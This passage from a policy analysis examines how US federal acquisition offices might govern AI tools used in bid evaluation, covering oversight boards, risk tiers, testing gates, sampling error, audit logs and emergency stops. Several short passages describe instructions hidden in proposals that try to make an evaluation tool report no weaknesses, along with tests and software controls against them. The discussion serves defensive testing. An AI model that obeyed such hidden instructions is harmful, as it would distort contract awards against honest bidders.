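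But GAO also decides bid protests. Its organisation chart puts both its procurement lawyers and its audit teams under the comptroller general (GAO, 2025). If its AI auditor praised a tool and a losing bidder then challenged an award that relied on it, the bidder could reasonably doubt that GAO would consider the case afresh. The auditing standards treat all units of an audit organisation as one when assessing independence. That rule applies to audits, not protest decisions, but both raise much the same concern about appearances. GAO could reduce the problem by auditing only completed competitions and never certifying a tool in advance.

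Capacity is another obstacle. FedScoop reported that in 2026 GAO's acting head told a House subcommittee that shrinking resources and retirements had hit its information technology group "particularly hard", amid almost 200 departures across the organisation. A House panel had backed a 48 percent budget cut in 2025, although GAO's funding ended up roughly flat. But in November, Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that a new bill would give GAO nearly 6 percent more. GAO would still have limited room to start this work by itself. According to MeriTalk, its then head said in 2025 that Congress had mandated or requested 95 percent of its work.

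GAO's independence also depends on who runs it. The president nominates the comptroller general from a list proposed by Congress, and the Senate confirms the choice, according to GAO (2026). An acting head has held the post since 30 December 2025. In the opinion piece *Russell Vought's Plan to Wreck the GAO for the Next 15 Years*, Noah (2026) strongly opposes appointing Eric Ueland, an OMB deputy who would serve for 15 years if confirmed. The piece is about GAO as a whole, but the appointment would raise a particular difficulty for AI audits, because GAO would be checking agencies against policies written by its head's former office.

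Inspectors general already have the power to audit an acquisition office's AI tools, so Congress may not need a new institution to conduct every audit. But the Congressional Research Service reports that recent personnel actions have raised doubts about inspectors general's independence, and that staff and budget cuts appear to have affected at least some of their offices. Even so, the most practical arrangement for now would be for inspectors general to audit individual tools and for Congress to ask GAO to look for patterns across agencies. A dedicated auditor would make more sense if those audits did not happen, or if the same problems kept turning up and no one fixed them.

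### Shared responsibility and delay

A board can also make oversight worse. Suppose the privacy officer finds no personal data in a bid-summary tool, the cybersecurity officer approves the server and the lawyer sees no prohibited use. Each has cleared one part of the tool, but nobody has decided whether its summaries are accurate enough to influence a major award. If they aren't, each member can blame the others. Some evaluators may also quietly use a chatbot the board has never reviewed if approval takes months.

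Arthur D. Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, makes a related complaint in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026). A tool may pass its legal and procurement reviews, but someone may later suspect that staff are using it outside the assumptions behind its approval. Sidney wants agencies to decide before deployment who can pause, override or suspend the tool, so that this person does not have to get through "an internal maze" of reviews first. The commentary offers no cases or data, but the HAAF board has the gap it describes, and a board drawn from so many functions could easily create the same delays.

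One option is to give each use of AI a named owner. Roe and Turnipseed propose that acquisition plans identify the officials accountable for each use. The owner of a bid-summary tool, for example, would make sure it was tested, know which version evaluators were using, and answer for its problems. This works only if the owner has real authority. A junior contract specialist who is named as owner but cannot refuse a director's request will mainly take the blame when something goes wrong.

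Delegation avoids much of the delay. Under Roe and Turnipseed's "tiered authorization" model, staff could use low-risk tools by default, while uses that materially influence a decision would require documented approval and trained users. An office could let a supervisor approve software that renames files and reserve board review for software that drafts evaluations. But a low-risk use may become a high-risk one without anyone seeking new approval, for instance if a tool approved for formatting starts rewriting evaluators' findings. Approval should therefore cover a stated use, not everything the product can do.

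The third reply is an emergency stop that one person can use without a meeting. Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it, because evaluators can usually read proposals themselves while the board investigates. Someone other than the tool's owner should approve the restart, since the owner may be under pressure to resume work.

The HAAF does not allocate these powers in detail. An office could divide them like this:

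| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Is consulted | Monitors | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to format or route files | Any trained employee | Supervisor, within limits set by the board | Cybersecurity staff | Supervisor | Supervisor or tool owner |
| Use AI to check bids against submission instructions | Contracting team | One board member with delegated authority | Lawyer, developer and cybersecurity staff | Contract specialist running the checks | Contracting officer for one competition; owner or board chair for the whole office |
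| Use AI to draft evaluation findings | Contracting team and tool owner | Board chair, after hearing the members | Evaluators, independent tester and, by invitation, the vendor | Owner and independent tester | Contracting officer for one competition; owner, cybersecurity chief or board chair for the whole office |
| Restart a suspended tool | Tool owner | Board chair | The person who stopped it and the independent tester | Independent tester | The same people as before |
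| Award the contract | Evaluators report their findings | Source selection authority | Lawyer and evaluators | Auditors, afterwards | Contracting officials or a court, never the board |

The objection is much weaker under these arrangements. It remains strong against a board that votes on every tool and records only a collective decision. Staff would also have to believe they could stop a tool without damaging their careers, which a table of powers can't guarantee.

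### Power over tools and power over awards

The table includes its last row because a board could gradually start judging bids, a task OMB leaves to the officials who already have that authority.

Suppose evaluators have used AI summaries to read six of twelve proposals when someone discovers that the tool skips tables. The board chair can suspend the tool throughout the office, and the contracting officer cannot keep using it even if the deadline is close. The board should tell the contracting officer which version was faulty and which summaries it produced. The contracting officer decides whether evaluators must reread the first six proposals, and the source selection authority decides whether the evaluation is sound enough to support an award. The board shouldn't suggest that a company deserves a better rating, even if its investigation makes that seem obvious.

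The separation also protects contracting officers from the board. Approval should allow them to use a tool without requiring them to. If the board could require it, an officer who doubted the tool's summaries might have to defend an evaluation they had wanted to do another way.

Most of the board's work doesn't require access to live bids. When an incident requires it, the contracting officer could authorise two or three members to read the relevant passages and give the others a description without names or prices. Keeping the group small reduces the chance that a board member learns about one company's prices and then advises on another competition.

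### Rules for the charter

Existing charters offer some useful models, although they cover whole agencies or states rather than a single acquisition office. NASA's deputy administrator chairs its board and is the sole decision-maker, while the other members advise and the Chief AI Officer serves as the alternate. The Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Charter of the Alabama Technology Quality Assurance Board* (2026) gives seven state agencies a permanent vote on proposed uses of new technologies, but requires the chair to ratify every approval or denial. The State of Oregon's draft *Enterprise AI Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) creates a committee that only advises the state's chief information officer.

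NASA's arrangement suits an acquisition office best, because everyone knows who made the decision. The chair should not be the head of contracting, who benefits most directly from faster awards. A deputy from outside the contracting chain would be a better choice, if the agency can spare one.

A quorum based only on numbers can leave out expertise that a decision needs. Alabama requires a majority of voting members, so four of its seven agencies are enough. Under the same rule, an acquisition board's privacy, cybersecurity, legal and data members could approve a bid-evaluation tool with no acquisition expert present. A better quorum rule would require at least one person who understands source selection, one who can question the technology and one responsible for compliance.

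NASA, Alabama and the FTC plan for quarterly meetings, with extra ones as needed, but none of their charters gives the board a deadline for its decisions. A request that just misses a quarterly meeting could wait about 13 weeks, which is longer than market research takes without AI in the hypothetical VA example. The FTC's *Data and AI Governance Board Charter and Membership* also has no rules on quorum, voting or stopping a tool.

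An acquisition board should therefore be able to decide between meetings. For example, it might have five working days for a routine request and 20 for an evaluation tool. If it missed the longer deadline, the request should go to a more senior official. Automatic approval would reward the board for doing nothing, and automatic refusal would let one overworked member block a useful tool indefinitely.

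The charter also needs a route for appeals. Under the charter of NASA's AI board, someone who wants a decision reconsidered can take it to the Mission Support Council, to which the board reports, though such requests are expected to be rare. An acquisition office could send appeals to its agency's AI governance board. Any emergency stop should stay in force until the appeal is over.

When one person decides, a written record of dissent becomes more important. A tester who believes a tool omits too much should be able to attach a short explanation to the decision, and the chair should have to answer it. If the tool later fails, an auditor can see whether anyone warned about the problem and why the chair went ahead. A board member could also take evidence of a serious problem to the inspector general. Most inspectors general must immediately report problems they judge "particularly serious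 or flagrant" to the agency head, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress unaltered.

The board also needs someone to run it. NASA's chair appoints a board manager who prepares agendas, tracks actions and records decisions. An acquisition board would need a similar manager. It would also need some of a tester's time, because members with other full-time jobs are unlikely to check override samples themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) divides the work between a board that makes decisions and a committee that puts its approach to risk into practice, according to GSA's *AI governance*. A small office may not have enough people for both a board and a committee, and could share a tester with other offices.

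Staffing may be the hardest part to get right. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the Pentagon's new AI strategy turns governance into "a negotiable exception" while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the acquisition workforce. It warns that officials are gaining the power to waive safeguards faster than they are gaining the capacity to judge when a waiver is safe. An oversight board with wide powers but only one part-time assistant could have the same problem.

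### Training for each role

Roe and Turnipseed want training to depend on a person's job, and they would make it a condition of using tools that need human approval or continuous supervision. Everyone in the office would learn what AI can and can't do, how to protect sensitive data and when to disclose its use. The other three groups would learn more specific skills:

- Contract specialists, contracting officer's representatives and analysts would practise checking citations, spotting warning signs and recording how they used AI.
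- Supervisors and the staff who support the source selection authority would learn to choose oversight tiers, approve uses and set standards for acceptable output.
- Technical and governance leaders would study monitoring, security testing, incident response and preparation for audits.

The practical exercises sound more useful than a general course on AI. An evaluator reviewing an AI-drafted finding would trace every factual claim to the proposal, compare the finding with the solicitation's criteria and look for criteria the tool had added. Someone checking AI-assisted market research would ask whether the sources were varied and recent and whether the summary had left out evidence against its conclusion. Roe and Turnipseed also recommend rehearsals where staff practise intervening under realistic conditions. For example, a contracting officer could discover a faulty summary two days before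 a deadline and have to stop the tool, tell the board and continue the evaluation by hand.

The plan names the staff who support the source selection authority but, oddly, not the official who makes the award decision. That official may never use the tool, but still needs to recognise when an evaluation report repeats AI-written reasoning that nobody has checked. Board members, in turn, need training in source selection. A cybersecurity officer who has never seen one should work through a past example before voting on software that will be used in the next.

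## How a board reviews a tool, from first use to withdrawal

Suppose an evaluation team asks the oversight board to approve software that reads proposals and drafts descriptions of their weaknesses. The board has to decide how closely people must control the software, what tests it must pass and when to withdraw it. The HAAF gives steps for making these decisions in an acquisition office. But Roe and Turnipseed do not report a trial of it, and they let each agency set most of the numbers, such as pass marks and retesting dates.

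Two broader frameworks supply steps that the HAAF lacks. *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, wrote the guide and is now revising it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives agencies and auditors questions to ask about an AI system, and was published before generative AI was common in government.

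Part of the HAAF's policy basis was already out of date when the paper appeared. Roe and Turnipseed repeatedly cite M-24-10, which OMB had already replaced. They also describe Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as still in force, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The practical effect is limited because, as the think tank Brookings notes, M-25-21 continues the earlier governance structures. A policy analyst told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that agencies should refine their existing work and not throw it out. An office can therefore follow the HAAF's steps, but the board has to record separately whether a use is high-impact under the current rules, because a HAAF tier does not determine that.

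### Whether the task needs AI

The HAAF starts with how much control a use of AI needs. NIST wants organisations to decide first whether to go ahead with AI at all, and to consider workable alternatives that don't use it.

Suppose a board is reviewing an AI compliance checker for a solicitation that limits the technical volume to 50 pages and asks for three attachments. Ordinary software can count the pages and look for the files, and it will give the same answer every time. A language model is useful only where an instruction needs interpretation, for example if a bidder has put its organisation chart inside a section called "Our team". The board could approve ordinary software for the page and file checks and limit the AI to the unclear cases.

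NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, also suggests cataloguing failed designs. A board could keep a short list of the tools it has rejected, with the reasons, so that another team does not propose the same one a year later.

### Six questions and four tiers

The HAAF's tiers run from the strictest control at Tier 0 to the loosest at Tier 3. (Canada's impact levels run the other way, so an office that borrows from both could easily mix them up.)

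- Tier 0: AI may retrieve information or help with drafting, but it may not recommend or make a decision. Roe and Turnipseed reserve this tier for matters such as whether a company is eligible or responsible.
- Tier 1: AI may make recommendations, such as draft evaluation narratives, but a person must review the reasoning and approve each output before anyone uses it.
- Tier 2: AI may carry out limited tasks while a person monitors it and can step in quickly.
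- Tier 3: AI may work with minimal oversight on administrative tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and hardly matter.

The board answers six questions to choose a tier. The table applies them to three hypothetical tools: one that formats internal documents, one that checks proposals against the submission instructions, and one that drafts write-ups of weaknesses in proposals.

| Question | Formatting aid | Compliance checker | Weakness drafter |
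|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output affect an award, a contractor's rating, a payment, or rights or safety? | No | Yes, if staff reject a bid because of it | Yes |
| Does using the tool make a protest much more likely? | No | Possibly, after a wrong flag | Yes |
| Can staff correct an error before it does harm, without major cost or delay? | Yes | Yes, if someone checks the flag first | Only if an evaluator compares the draft with the proposal |
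| Is the tool working outside the material the office tested? | Unlikely | Yes, if the solicitation has an unusual structure | Yes, if the office is buying something new |
| Can a reviewer reproduce or understand the basis for the output? | Yes | Yes, if it cites the instruction and the page | Partly |
| Could someone deliberately manipulate it? | They would gain little | Yes | Yes, with hidden instructions or text written to please the tool |
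| **Tier** | **3** | **2, with approval of any flag that could exclude a bid** | **1** |

Roe and Turnipseed don't explain how to combine the answers. Counting the yeses would not work, because a yes is worrying on four of the questions and reassuring on the other two. It seems safer to let the most worrying answer set the tier.

When considering protests, it is better for a board to ask how strong a protest would be if the bidder knew exactly how the office had used the tool. A board that asks only how likely a protest is might supervise a secret tool less strictly than a disclosed one, because a company can hardly protest if it does not know that the office used a tool to read its proposal.

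Some uses, which Roe and Turnipseed call "tripwires", require human approval whatever the other answers are. They include any use in source selection judgments, including technical acceptability, trade-offs between price and quality, past-performance narratives and justifications for buying from a single company, and any use that could influence enforcement or eligibility decisions. The eligibility tripwire overlaps with Tier 0, which forbids AI recommendations on eligibility altogether, so the stricter rule should apply. A tool could collect a company's financial records for the contracting officer, but it could not suggest that the company is unfit.

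The formatting aid clearly belongs in Tier 3. Roe and Turnipseed also put the removal of duplicate files there, but only for records that play no part in a decision. This condition matters because if a bidder sends a corrected price volume that looks almost identical to the original, software that deletes one of them could change the competition.

Roe and Turnipseed give compliance checks as an example of Tier 2, which suits a checker that only flags possible problems. But if staff throw out a bid because the checker could not find a required form, the tool has helped decide whether the bid is acceptable, and their own rule then requires approval. So a contract specialist can monitor the routine checks but should confirm every flag that could exclude a company. The specialist should also look at some proposals that the tool passed, because a missed violation could let one company use 60 pages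 when its rivals kept to 50.

The weakness drafter is in Tier 1 because it takes part in a source selection judgment. Good performance cannot move it to Tier 2.

A tool's tier can also change. Tier 1 applies when data quality is uncertain or the model is new or recently updated, so the compliance checker should start there. Roe and Turnipseed don't say how long a model counts as new. Passing the office's tests is a better criterion than a fixed number of weeks. After an update, a person would approve every result until the new version had passed those tests again.

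Reviewing every purchase from scratch would be slow. For high-impact AI, OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks. A board could do the same for all its tools. It might approve the compliance checker once for routine IT purchases, and review it again when someone wants to use it for hospital construction.

### Four assurance gates

Once a use has a tier, it has to pass four assurance gates, and riskier uses need more evidence. Roe and Turnipseed say a tool must satisfy all four before anyone uses it. Gates C and D deal with what happens during use, so the sensible reading is that the office must have its monitoring plan and audit arrangements ready before launch.

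Gate A is a written definition of the tool's intended use and the data behind it. It covers the tool's purpose, the decisions it may inform, prohibited uses, known limitations, and privacy and data rights. For the weakness drafter, the definition might allow the tool to suggest weaknesses against the published technical criteria, but not to propose ratings, compare bidders or read price volumes. Staff can then recognise misuse. The office also has to record where the training data came from, or obtain a statement about its origin from the vendor. The board should label the vendor's statement as unverified if it cannot check it.

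At Gate B, the office tests the tool on realistic documents. It might run the weakness drafter on 30 old proposals for which experienced evaluators have already recorded findings. Testers should count invented and missed weaknesses separately, because invented ones harm the bidder and missed ones can leave the government with a poor contractor. They also need to look into cases where the tool and the original evaluators disagree, because the evaluators may have been wrong. GAO wants performance measures to be reproducible, so testers should run the same proposal several times. The office would have trouble defending a tool that finds four weaknesses in one run and seven in another.

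Gate B also includes attempts to manipulate the tool. A tester could hide a sentence in a proposal that tells the software to report no weaknesses. If the tool produces scores or rankings, Roe and Turnipseed want the office to check its calibration, meaning whether findings it rates as 80 percent certain are right about 80 percent of the time. They also want the office to compare error rates for different types of vendor where feasible. Thirty proposals might include only eight from small businesses, too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

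NIST adds that the assessors should include experts who did not build the tool or people from outside, that test conditions should resemble real use, and that the office should write down any risks it can't measure. Tests on old proposals, for example, won't show whether tired evaluators read the cited pages the night before a deadline. NIST's *Manage* also recommends recording residual risks, those that remain after all the precautions, so that the person approving the tool can see what they are accepting.

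At Gate C, the monitoring stage, the office watches for drift, tracks how often users override the tool, and sets rollback criteria, the conditions for going back to an earlier version or method. GAO distinguishes data drift, where the incoming material changes, from model drift, where the relationship between the material and the tool's predictions changes. For example, a tool tested on older proposals would face data drift if many new ones were written by AI.

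GAO adds that the office should decide in advance how much drift it will accept. Suppose 2 percent of the tool's statements were wrong in testing and the board sets a limit of 4 percent. In a monthly check of 150 statements, those rates amount to about three errors and six, a difference that could easily be chance. The board would need larger samples, or several months of combined results, to tell whether the tool had become worse.

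How often a board should check a tool depends partly on how quickly the material it handles changes. According to GAO, software that detects phishing needs more frequent monitoring than software that recognises objects in images, because phishers change their tactics. Bidders also adapt to whatever wins contracts, so evaluation tools probably need fairly frequent checks. There is no agreed schedule, and NIST (2026) listed how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks among its open questions.

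Gate D is a periodic independent audit of the tool's performance, its security and the decisions people made with it. Roe and Turnipseed suggest using GAO's framework as a checklist. One of its most useful questions is how far the office has followed its own procedures for human supervision. GAO also tells auditors to collect assessments of how work is divided between people and the AI system. An auditor could discover that the rules require approval of every finding but the schedule gives evaluators no time to read the findings.

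### The AI Oversight Annex

The results need to reach the people running a particular competition. Roe and Turnipseed propose adding an AI Oversight Annex to the acquisition plan and the source selection plan, two documents officials already use. The annex lists where the team will use AI, the tier of each use, the officials accountable for it and the events that require someone to escalate a problem.

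An entry for the weakness drafter might list the approved version and limit the tool to reading the technical volumes. It would place the use in Tier 1 and name the evaluation chair as the accountable official, whom evaluators would contact if the tool cited a page that did not contain the claimed text. If this happened in two proposals, the chair might have to stop using the tool and inform the board.

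It also helps to write down how the team will handle AI errors before any proposals arrive. If the team decides after learning which company an error affects, a losing bidder may suspect that it chose the rule to suit the result.

### The Veterans Affairs example

Roe and Turnipseed illustrate Tier 1 with the VA market-research exercise. They call it hypothetical, although much of their account reads as if it happened.

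The 75 or more responses, at about 50 pages each, total at least 3,750 pages. The AI tool extracts each company's technical approach, rough costs, cybersecurity, technological maturity and other details. It also reports themes, such as that 65 percent of companies mention FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, and picks out unusual ideas from small businesses.

Staff check their sample of about 20 percent for hallucinations and for marketing language that the tool has treated as proven capability. After they revise the prompts once, agreement rises above 95 percent. Specialists then interpret the themes and notice that many companies have underestimated the VA's privacy requirements, so they strengthen that part of the draft work statement. They also change the statement to favour modular systems introduced in phases. For each theme, staff record whether they accepted, changed or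 rejected the tool's version, with a reason and a link to the source.

The reduction from 8–12 weeks to two or three is hard to assess, even as an illustration. At two minutes a page, one person could read 3,750 pages in 125 hours, or about three working weeks. Much of the 8–12 weeks must therefore go to analysis, meetings and waiting for people, which faster extraction would not necessarily shorten.

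If staff revised the prompts to fix errors in one sample and then measured agreement on that same sample, the 95 percent figure would overstate the tool's accuracy. Roe and Turnipseed do not say whether staff drew a new sample. Comparing extracted data with its source also tests only what the tool found. To find what it missed, someone has to read at least some of the responses without relying on the summaries.

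### What a sample can miss

Roe and Turnipseed say human review of all outputs is mandatory, but the only detailed check they describe covers about a fifth of the data. Simple arithmetic shows when checking a fifth is enough.

If each statement has a probability *p* of being wrong and staff check *n* statements chosen independently at random, the probability that every checked statement is right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that staff find at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

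| Share of statements that are wrong | 50 checks | 90 checks | 150 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| 2% | 64% | 84% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | More than 99% |

With a 2 percent error rate, 50 checks have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error, and 150 have about a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers noticed only 70 percent of errors, 150 checks would have about an 88 percent chance of finding one.

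Checking a sample can also turn up one error while leaving many others unfound. The VA tool extracts roughly six kinds of information from each response, so 75 responses might produce 450 items, and a 20 percent sample would contain 90. At a 2 percent error rate, nine of the 450 items would be wrong, and checking the sample would catch about two on average. At a 5 percent rate, roughly what the example implies, about 18 errors would remain among the 360 unchecked items.

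The measured rate is uncertain too. If 86 of the 90 sampled items matched their sources, agreement would be just over 95 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 percent.

Sampling is weakest when a single error matters a lot. If the tool makes one false statement about one company, a random 20 percent sample has an 80 percent chance of missing it. Checking 15 complete responses is quicker than looking up 90 items scattered across 75, but if the tool has misread only one company's tables, staff have the same 80 percent chance of not opening that company's response.

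Sampling therefore suits work where small errors barely change the overall result. In the VA example, 65 percent of 75 companies is about 49. If the tool had misread four responses in the same direction, the real share would be about 60 or 71 percent, and the VA would still conclude that FHIR was popular. An office can also sample formatting, file routing and proposals that a compliance checker has passed, unless the sample turns up serious errors.

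Staff can sample the general themes in the tool's market research, but they should check every statement that supports a decision on whether to reserve a competition for small businesses. US agencies often make that decision by asking whether at least two small businesses are likely to make suitable offers. If the tool wrongly reports that one company lacks the necessary experience, small businesses could lose the reserved competition.

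In source selection, people should check every AI-generated statement they use in a finding about a bidder. These statements include strengths, weaknesses, past-performance narratives and claims that a price is unrealistic. A false strength can be as damaging as a false weakness, because it gives one bidder an advantage over the others. Evaluators also need to read the proposals themselves, since checking the tool's statements will not uncover strengths it missed.

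If a tool drafts 30 findings for each of 12 proposals and an evaluator needs ten minutes to check each finding, checking them all takes 60 hours. The board should see that estimate before approving the tool. If the evaluation team doesn't have that much time, it should ask for fewer AI-drafted findings or do without the tool.

### Connecting AI text to evidence

Checking every statement won't help much if evaluators only decide whether each one sounds right. Roe and Turnipseed propose "qualitative judgment anchors", which are short, plain-language criteria for common judgments, along with the evidence each judgment needs. For a past-performance narrative, the reviewer might have to cite the reference, explain why the earlier work was similar in scope and complexity, and point to specific facts in the record.

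An anchor for a weakness could require the evaluator to identify the requirement in the solicitation, find the relevant passage in the proposal and explain how the flaw increases the risk of poor performance. Suppose the tool writes, "The staffing plan provides limited capacity to respond to increased demand." This sounds reasonable, but the evaluator finds that the solicitation requires 12 analysts within 30 days, and the proposal offers 12 with six more on call. No requirement in the solicitation supports the criticism, and the proposal contradicts it.

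Claims that something is missing are harder to check, because no single page can prove that a proposal lacks a staffing plan. The evaluator should therefore record which volumes and headings they searched. They should also search for other terms, because the bidder may have called the plan a "resource schedule".

Even with anchors, an evaluator in a hurry can copy the tool's page number without opening the page. An anchor also must not introduce a new standard. If the solicitation asks for relevant experience, an anchor that accepts only contracts above $10 million would give evaluators a criterion that bidders never saw. The office should write its anchors alongside the solicitation and have a lawyer compare the two. Roe and Turnipseed also suggest a checklist for AI-generated narratives, with the same checks that evaluators would practise in training.

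The reviewer then accepts, changes or rejects the output. For Tier 1 findings, the log should include the tool's original text, its version, the source passages, the reviewer's name and the final wording. The reasons should depend on the decision:

- When accepting a draft, the reviewer records which passages they read and why these support the finding. A bare "accept" would look the same whether they spent ten minutes on it or two seconds.
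- When changing a draft, they explain what was wrong or incomplete. Correcting a comma is different from turning a serious weakness into a minor one, and the log should make that obvious.
- When rejecting a draft, they choose a reason such as "no support in the proposal" or "not an evaluation criterion", and add a short explanation.

Standard reasons for rejections let the board count problems across competitions. If half the rejections are marked "not an evaluation criterion", the tool may have poor instructions, which a developer can probably fix. Roe and Turnipseed want enough of a record for someone to trace how a person reached the decision, but they do not require a vendor to reveal everything about its model.

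### Suspending a tool during a competition

Roe and Turnipseed acknowledge that the gates do not deal with a tool that fails halfway through an evaluation. Their circuit breaker is meant to fill that gap by returning the work to people. A drift indicator, low confidence, or a protest that cites AI-generated content could trigger it.

Each trigger has weaknesses. A generative tool can assign high confidence to a false statement, so a confidence score is useful only if Gate B has shown that lower-scored outputs contain more errors. A drift indicator may react to harmless changes, such as a new proposal template. Protests about an evaluation often arrive after the award, when that competition has no AI-assisted work left to pause, though other teams using the same tool could still treat them as a warning. An office could add a more direct trigger, such as any invented quotation or sign that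 hidden text has influenced an output.

Going back to manual work also requires preparation. The evaluation schedule needs spare time, and evaluators need access to the proposals outside the tool. They also have to treat bidders consistently. If the tool fails after helping evaluators find weaknesses in half the proposals, they might review the rest more strictly or more leniently by hand. The contracting officer may have to repeat the earlier work, even where nobody has found an error.

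After an incident, GAO wants the agency to document the problem, the correction and its effect on the tool's output, so an entry such as "Updated the prompt" is not enough. The developer should rerun the failed case and cases the tool used to handle correctly, because a change that stops the tool from reporting false weaknesses may also make it miss real ones.

### Retesting, wider use and withdrawal

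A tool can become unreliable without an obvious failure. Roe and Turnipseed point out that a tool validated in 2024 may behave very differently on proposals from 2027. They recommend fully validating every tool on current data at fixed intervals, and automatically suspending it if the office misses the date. They add that no protest or court has tested this issue yet.

They don't suggest how long the cycle should be. A yearly test would be a reasonable starting point for evaluation tools, provided the office also retests after major changes. For high-impact AI, OMB already requires a reassessment schedule and a procedure for significant modifications. The office should avoid expiry dates that fall in the middle of a large competition. If one is approaching, it can test the tool before proposals arrive.

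When a tool succeeds in one office, other teams will want it. OMB encourages agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance, which could save an office from repeating basic tests. But GAO warns that a system that works in one place may perform poorly in another, and tells agencies to identify the conditions for wider use before expanding it. In medicine, for example, patients and data differ between hospitals. A tool that drafts good descriptions of weaknesses in software proposals may likewise struggle with construction drawings. The second office could reuse the security tests but should still try the tool on its own documents.

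The HAAF has no procedure for permanently retiring a tool. GAO suggests setting measures for deciding when to retire one, and regularly checking whether it is still useful as laws, resources and alternatives change. The rewrite of the FAR could make a compliance checker obsolete even if its software still works. A board might also retire a tool if checking its output takes longer than doing the work by hand.

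NIST adds that organisations should phase systems out without creating new risks. Unless the tool is dangerous, the office should withdraw it between competitions and warn the teams that depend on it. A developer should find out whether any other software uses the tool's output. The board manager can then remove staff access, update the inventory and list the competitions in which evaluators used the tool. The office should keep the records for those competitions, because a bidder may challenge an award after the tool has been withdrawn.

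## Records, technical controls and contract terms

A losing bidder may challenge an award months after an evaluator relied on an AI-drafted finding. By then the evaluator may have forgotten the details, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The office will struggle to explain the finding unless its software kept a record at the time.

### One weakness, entry by entry

Suppose an agency is buying a data-hosting service and requires bidders to restore all systems within four hours of an outage. An AI tool reads the proposal from a fictional company, Northfield, and suggests a weakness: "The proposal does not commit to a recovery time." It cites page 41, which describes backups but gives no recovery time. The evaluator searches further and finds a table on page 112 in which Northfield commits to restoring the main system within four hours but the reporting database within 24. The proposal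 does have a weakness, but a much smaller one than the tool suggested.

| Entry | What the record contains | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release the office approved in August | Which other competitions used it |
| Prompt version | Version 7 of the instructions, with the published criteria | Whether the office gave the tool the right criteria |
| Input | Northfield's amended technical volume, of which the model received pages 38–44 | Whether the tool had the current proposal and the relevant pages |
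| Output | The suggested weakness, word for word | What the evaluator saw |
| Source passage | Page 41, second paragraph | Whether the citation supports the claim |
| Reviewer | The evaluator's name | Whom to ask |
| Change made | "No recovery time" became "24 hours for the reporting database, against a required four" | How far the final finding differs from the draft |
| Reason | "Page 112 gives recovery times, but one misses the requirement" | Whether a person exercised judgment |
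| Time | Draft at 10:02, decision at 10:31 | Whether the evaluator had time to read the pages |

The input entry shows the cause of the mistake. The software had split the proposal into pieces and sent only seven pages, so the model never received the table on page 112. Without that entry, a developer might waste days rewriting the prompt.

An auditor can also use the log to check whether the office treated bidders equally. If a rival offered the same 24 hours, the auditor can see whether the tool flagged the offer and, if not, whether an evaluator noticed it. The office therefore needs to keep the suggestions that evaluators rejected and record which proposals the tool found nothing in.

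Roe and Turnipseed ask for most of these entries. They also want the office to keep the tool's rationale summaries and confidence indicators in the administrative record, the file a court reviews. The office should label these as model output so nobody mistakes them for an evaluator's reasons.

Rerunning the tool later can't replace the record. Generative tools can give different answers to the same question, and vendors retire models quickly. According to technology blogger Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. An agency that used that model in October and faced a protest in December could not have rerun it.

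Software should fill in every entry except the reason, which the evaluator has to write. Evaluators who paste proposals into a general chatbot and copy back the useful parts are unlikely to record the prompt or the version.

### Why ACQAIRE's tools point to passages

MITRE's ACQAIRE tools automatically record the source passage for each observation as an "evidence tag." Evaluators accept or reject the tag and record why. If a losing bidder later asks about a finding, officials can show the passage that led to it.

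Roe and Turnipseed prefer several "micro-tools", each with one narrow task, to a system that scores whole bids. They worry that evaluators will trust a score too much because it looks precise, and that nobody will be able to tell which parts of the proposal produced it. They also expect tags to keep errors from building up as one document feeds into the next, because each summary stays linked to the original text.

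Narrow tools are also easier to test. If a tool tags page 112 as relevant to recovery time, anyone can open the page and check, but there is no agreed correct score to compare with a tool's rating of 82 out of 100 for Northfield.

Roe and Turnipseed report no error rates for ACQAIRE and no comparison with evaluators working without tags, so the case for it rests on its design. Tags could also narrow what people read, because an evaluator who moves from tag to tag will miss any relevant passage the tool didn't tag. An office that wants to keep evaluators' judgment independent should probably choose neutral tags such as "recovery time" over tags such as "potential weakness", which already contain a judgment.

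### Controls inside the software

Access limits should follow the structure of the competition. Evaluators should be able to search only the proposals they are evaluating, and if the evaluation plan keeps prices from the technical team, that team must not be able to find them by searching in the tool. The same limits should apply to the tool's log, because it contains much of what is in the bids. Developers can often diagnose a fault from a copy of the log with names and prices removed.

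The pre-use tests on old proposals should run in the system that evaluators will use. Zava warns that a demonstration on a separate connection to the model would not show how the deployed service behaves. In the Northfield example, the model might have performed perfectly in such a demonstration, because the fault was in the software that chose which pages to send it.

The office needs defences against instructions hidden in bids, as well as tests. Software can compare the text a person sees on the page with the text the model receives, and alert an evaluator to any difference. The AI tool should not be able to send messages, open other files or change ratings, so that an instruction that gets through can do little more than spoil one draft. The test documents should also include harmless examples, since a cybersecurity company may quote a malicious instruction to explain how it would block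 one. Evaluators will soon ignore software that raises false alarms.

To monitor drift, the office can keep a fixed set of old proposals and run the tool on them every month and just before each competition. Because the proposals stay the same, any change in the results beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the model or the software around it.

If the tool's performance drops, the office may want to return to an earlier version, but it can do so only while the vendor still offers that version. Otherwise evaluators go back to working by hand. A good log makes this easier because it shows which proposals they had already reviewed with the tool and which version they had used.

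### Disclosure without a record

According to Burr & Forman, US Special Operations Command disclosed in notice H9240026RE001 that it might use AI. In the same notice, it described the tool as "an output-only system" and added, "Any generated report data is not saved."

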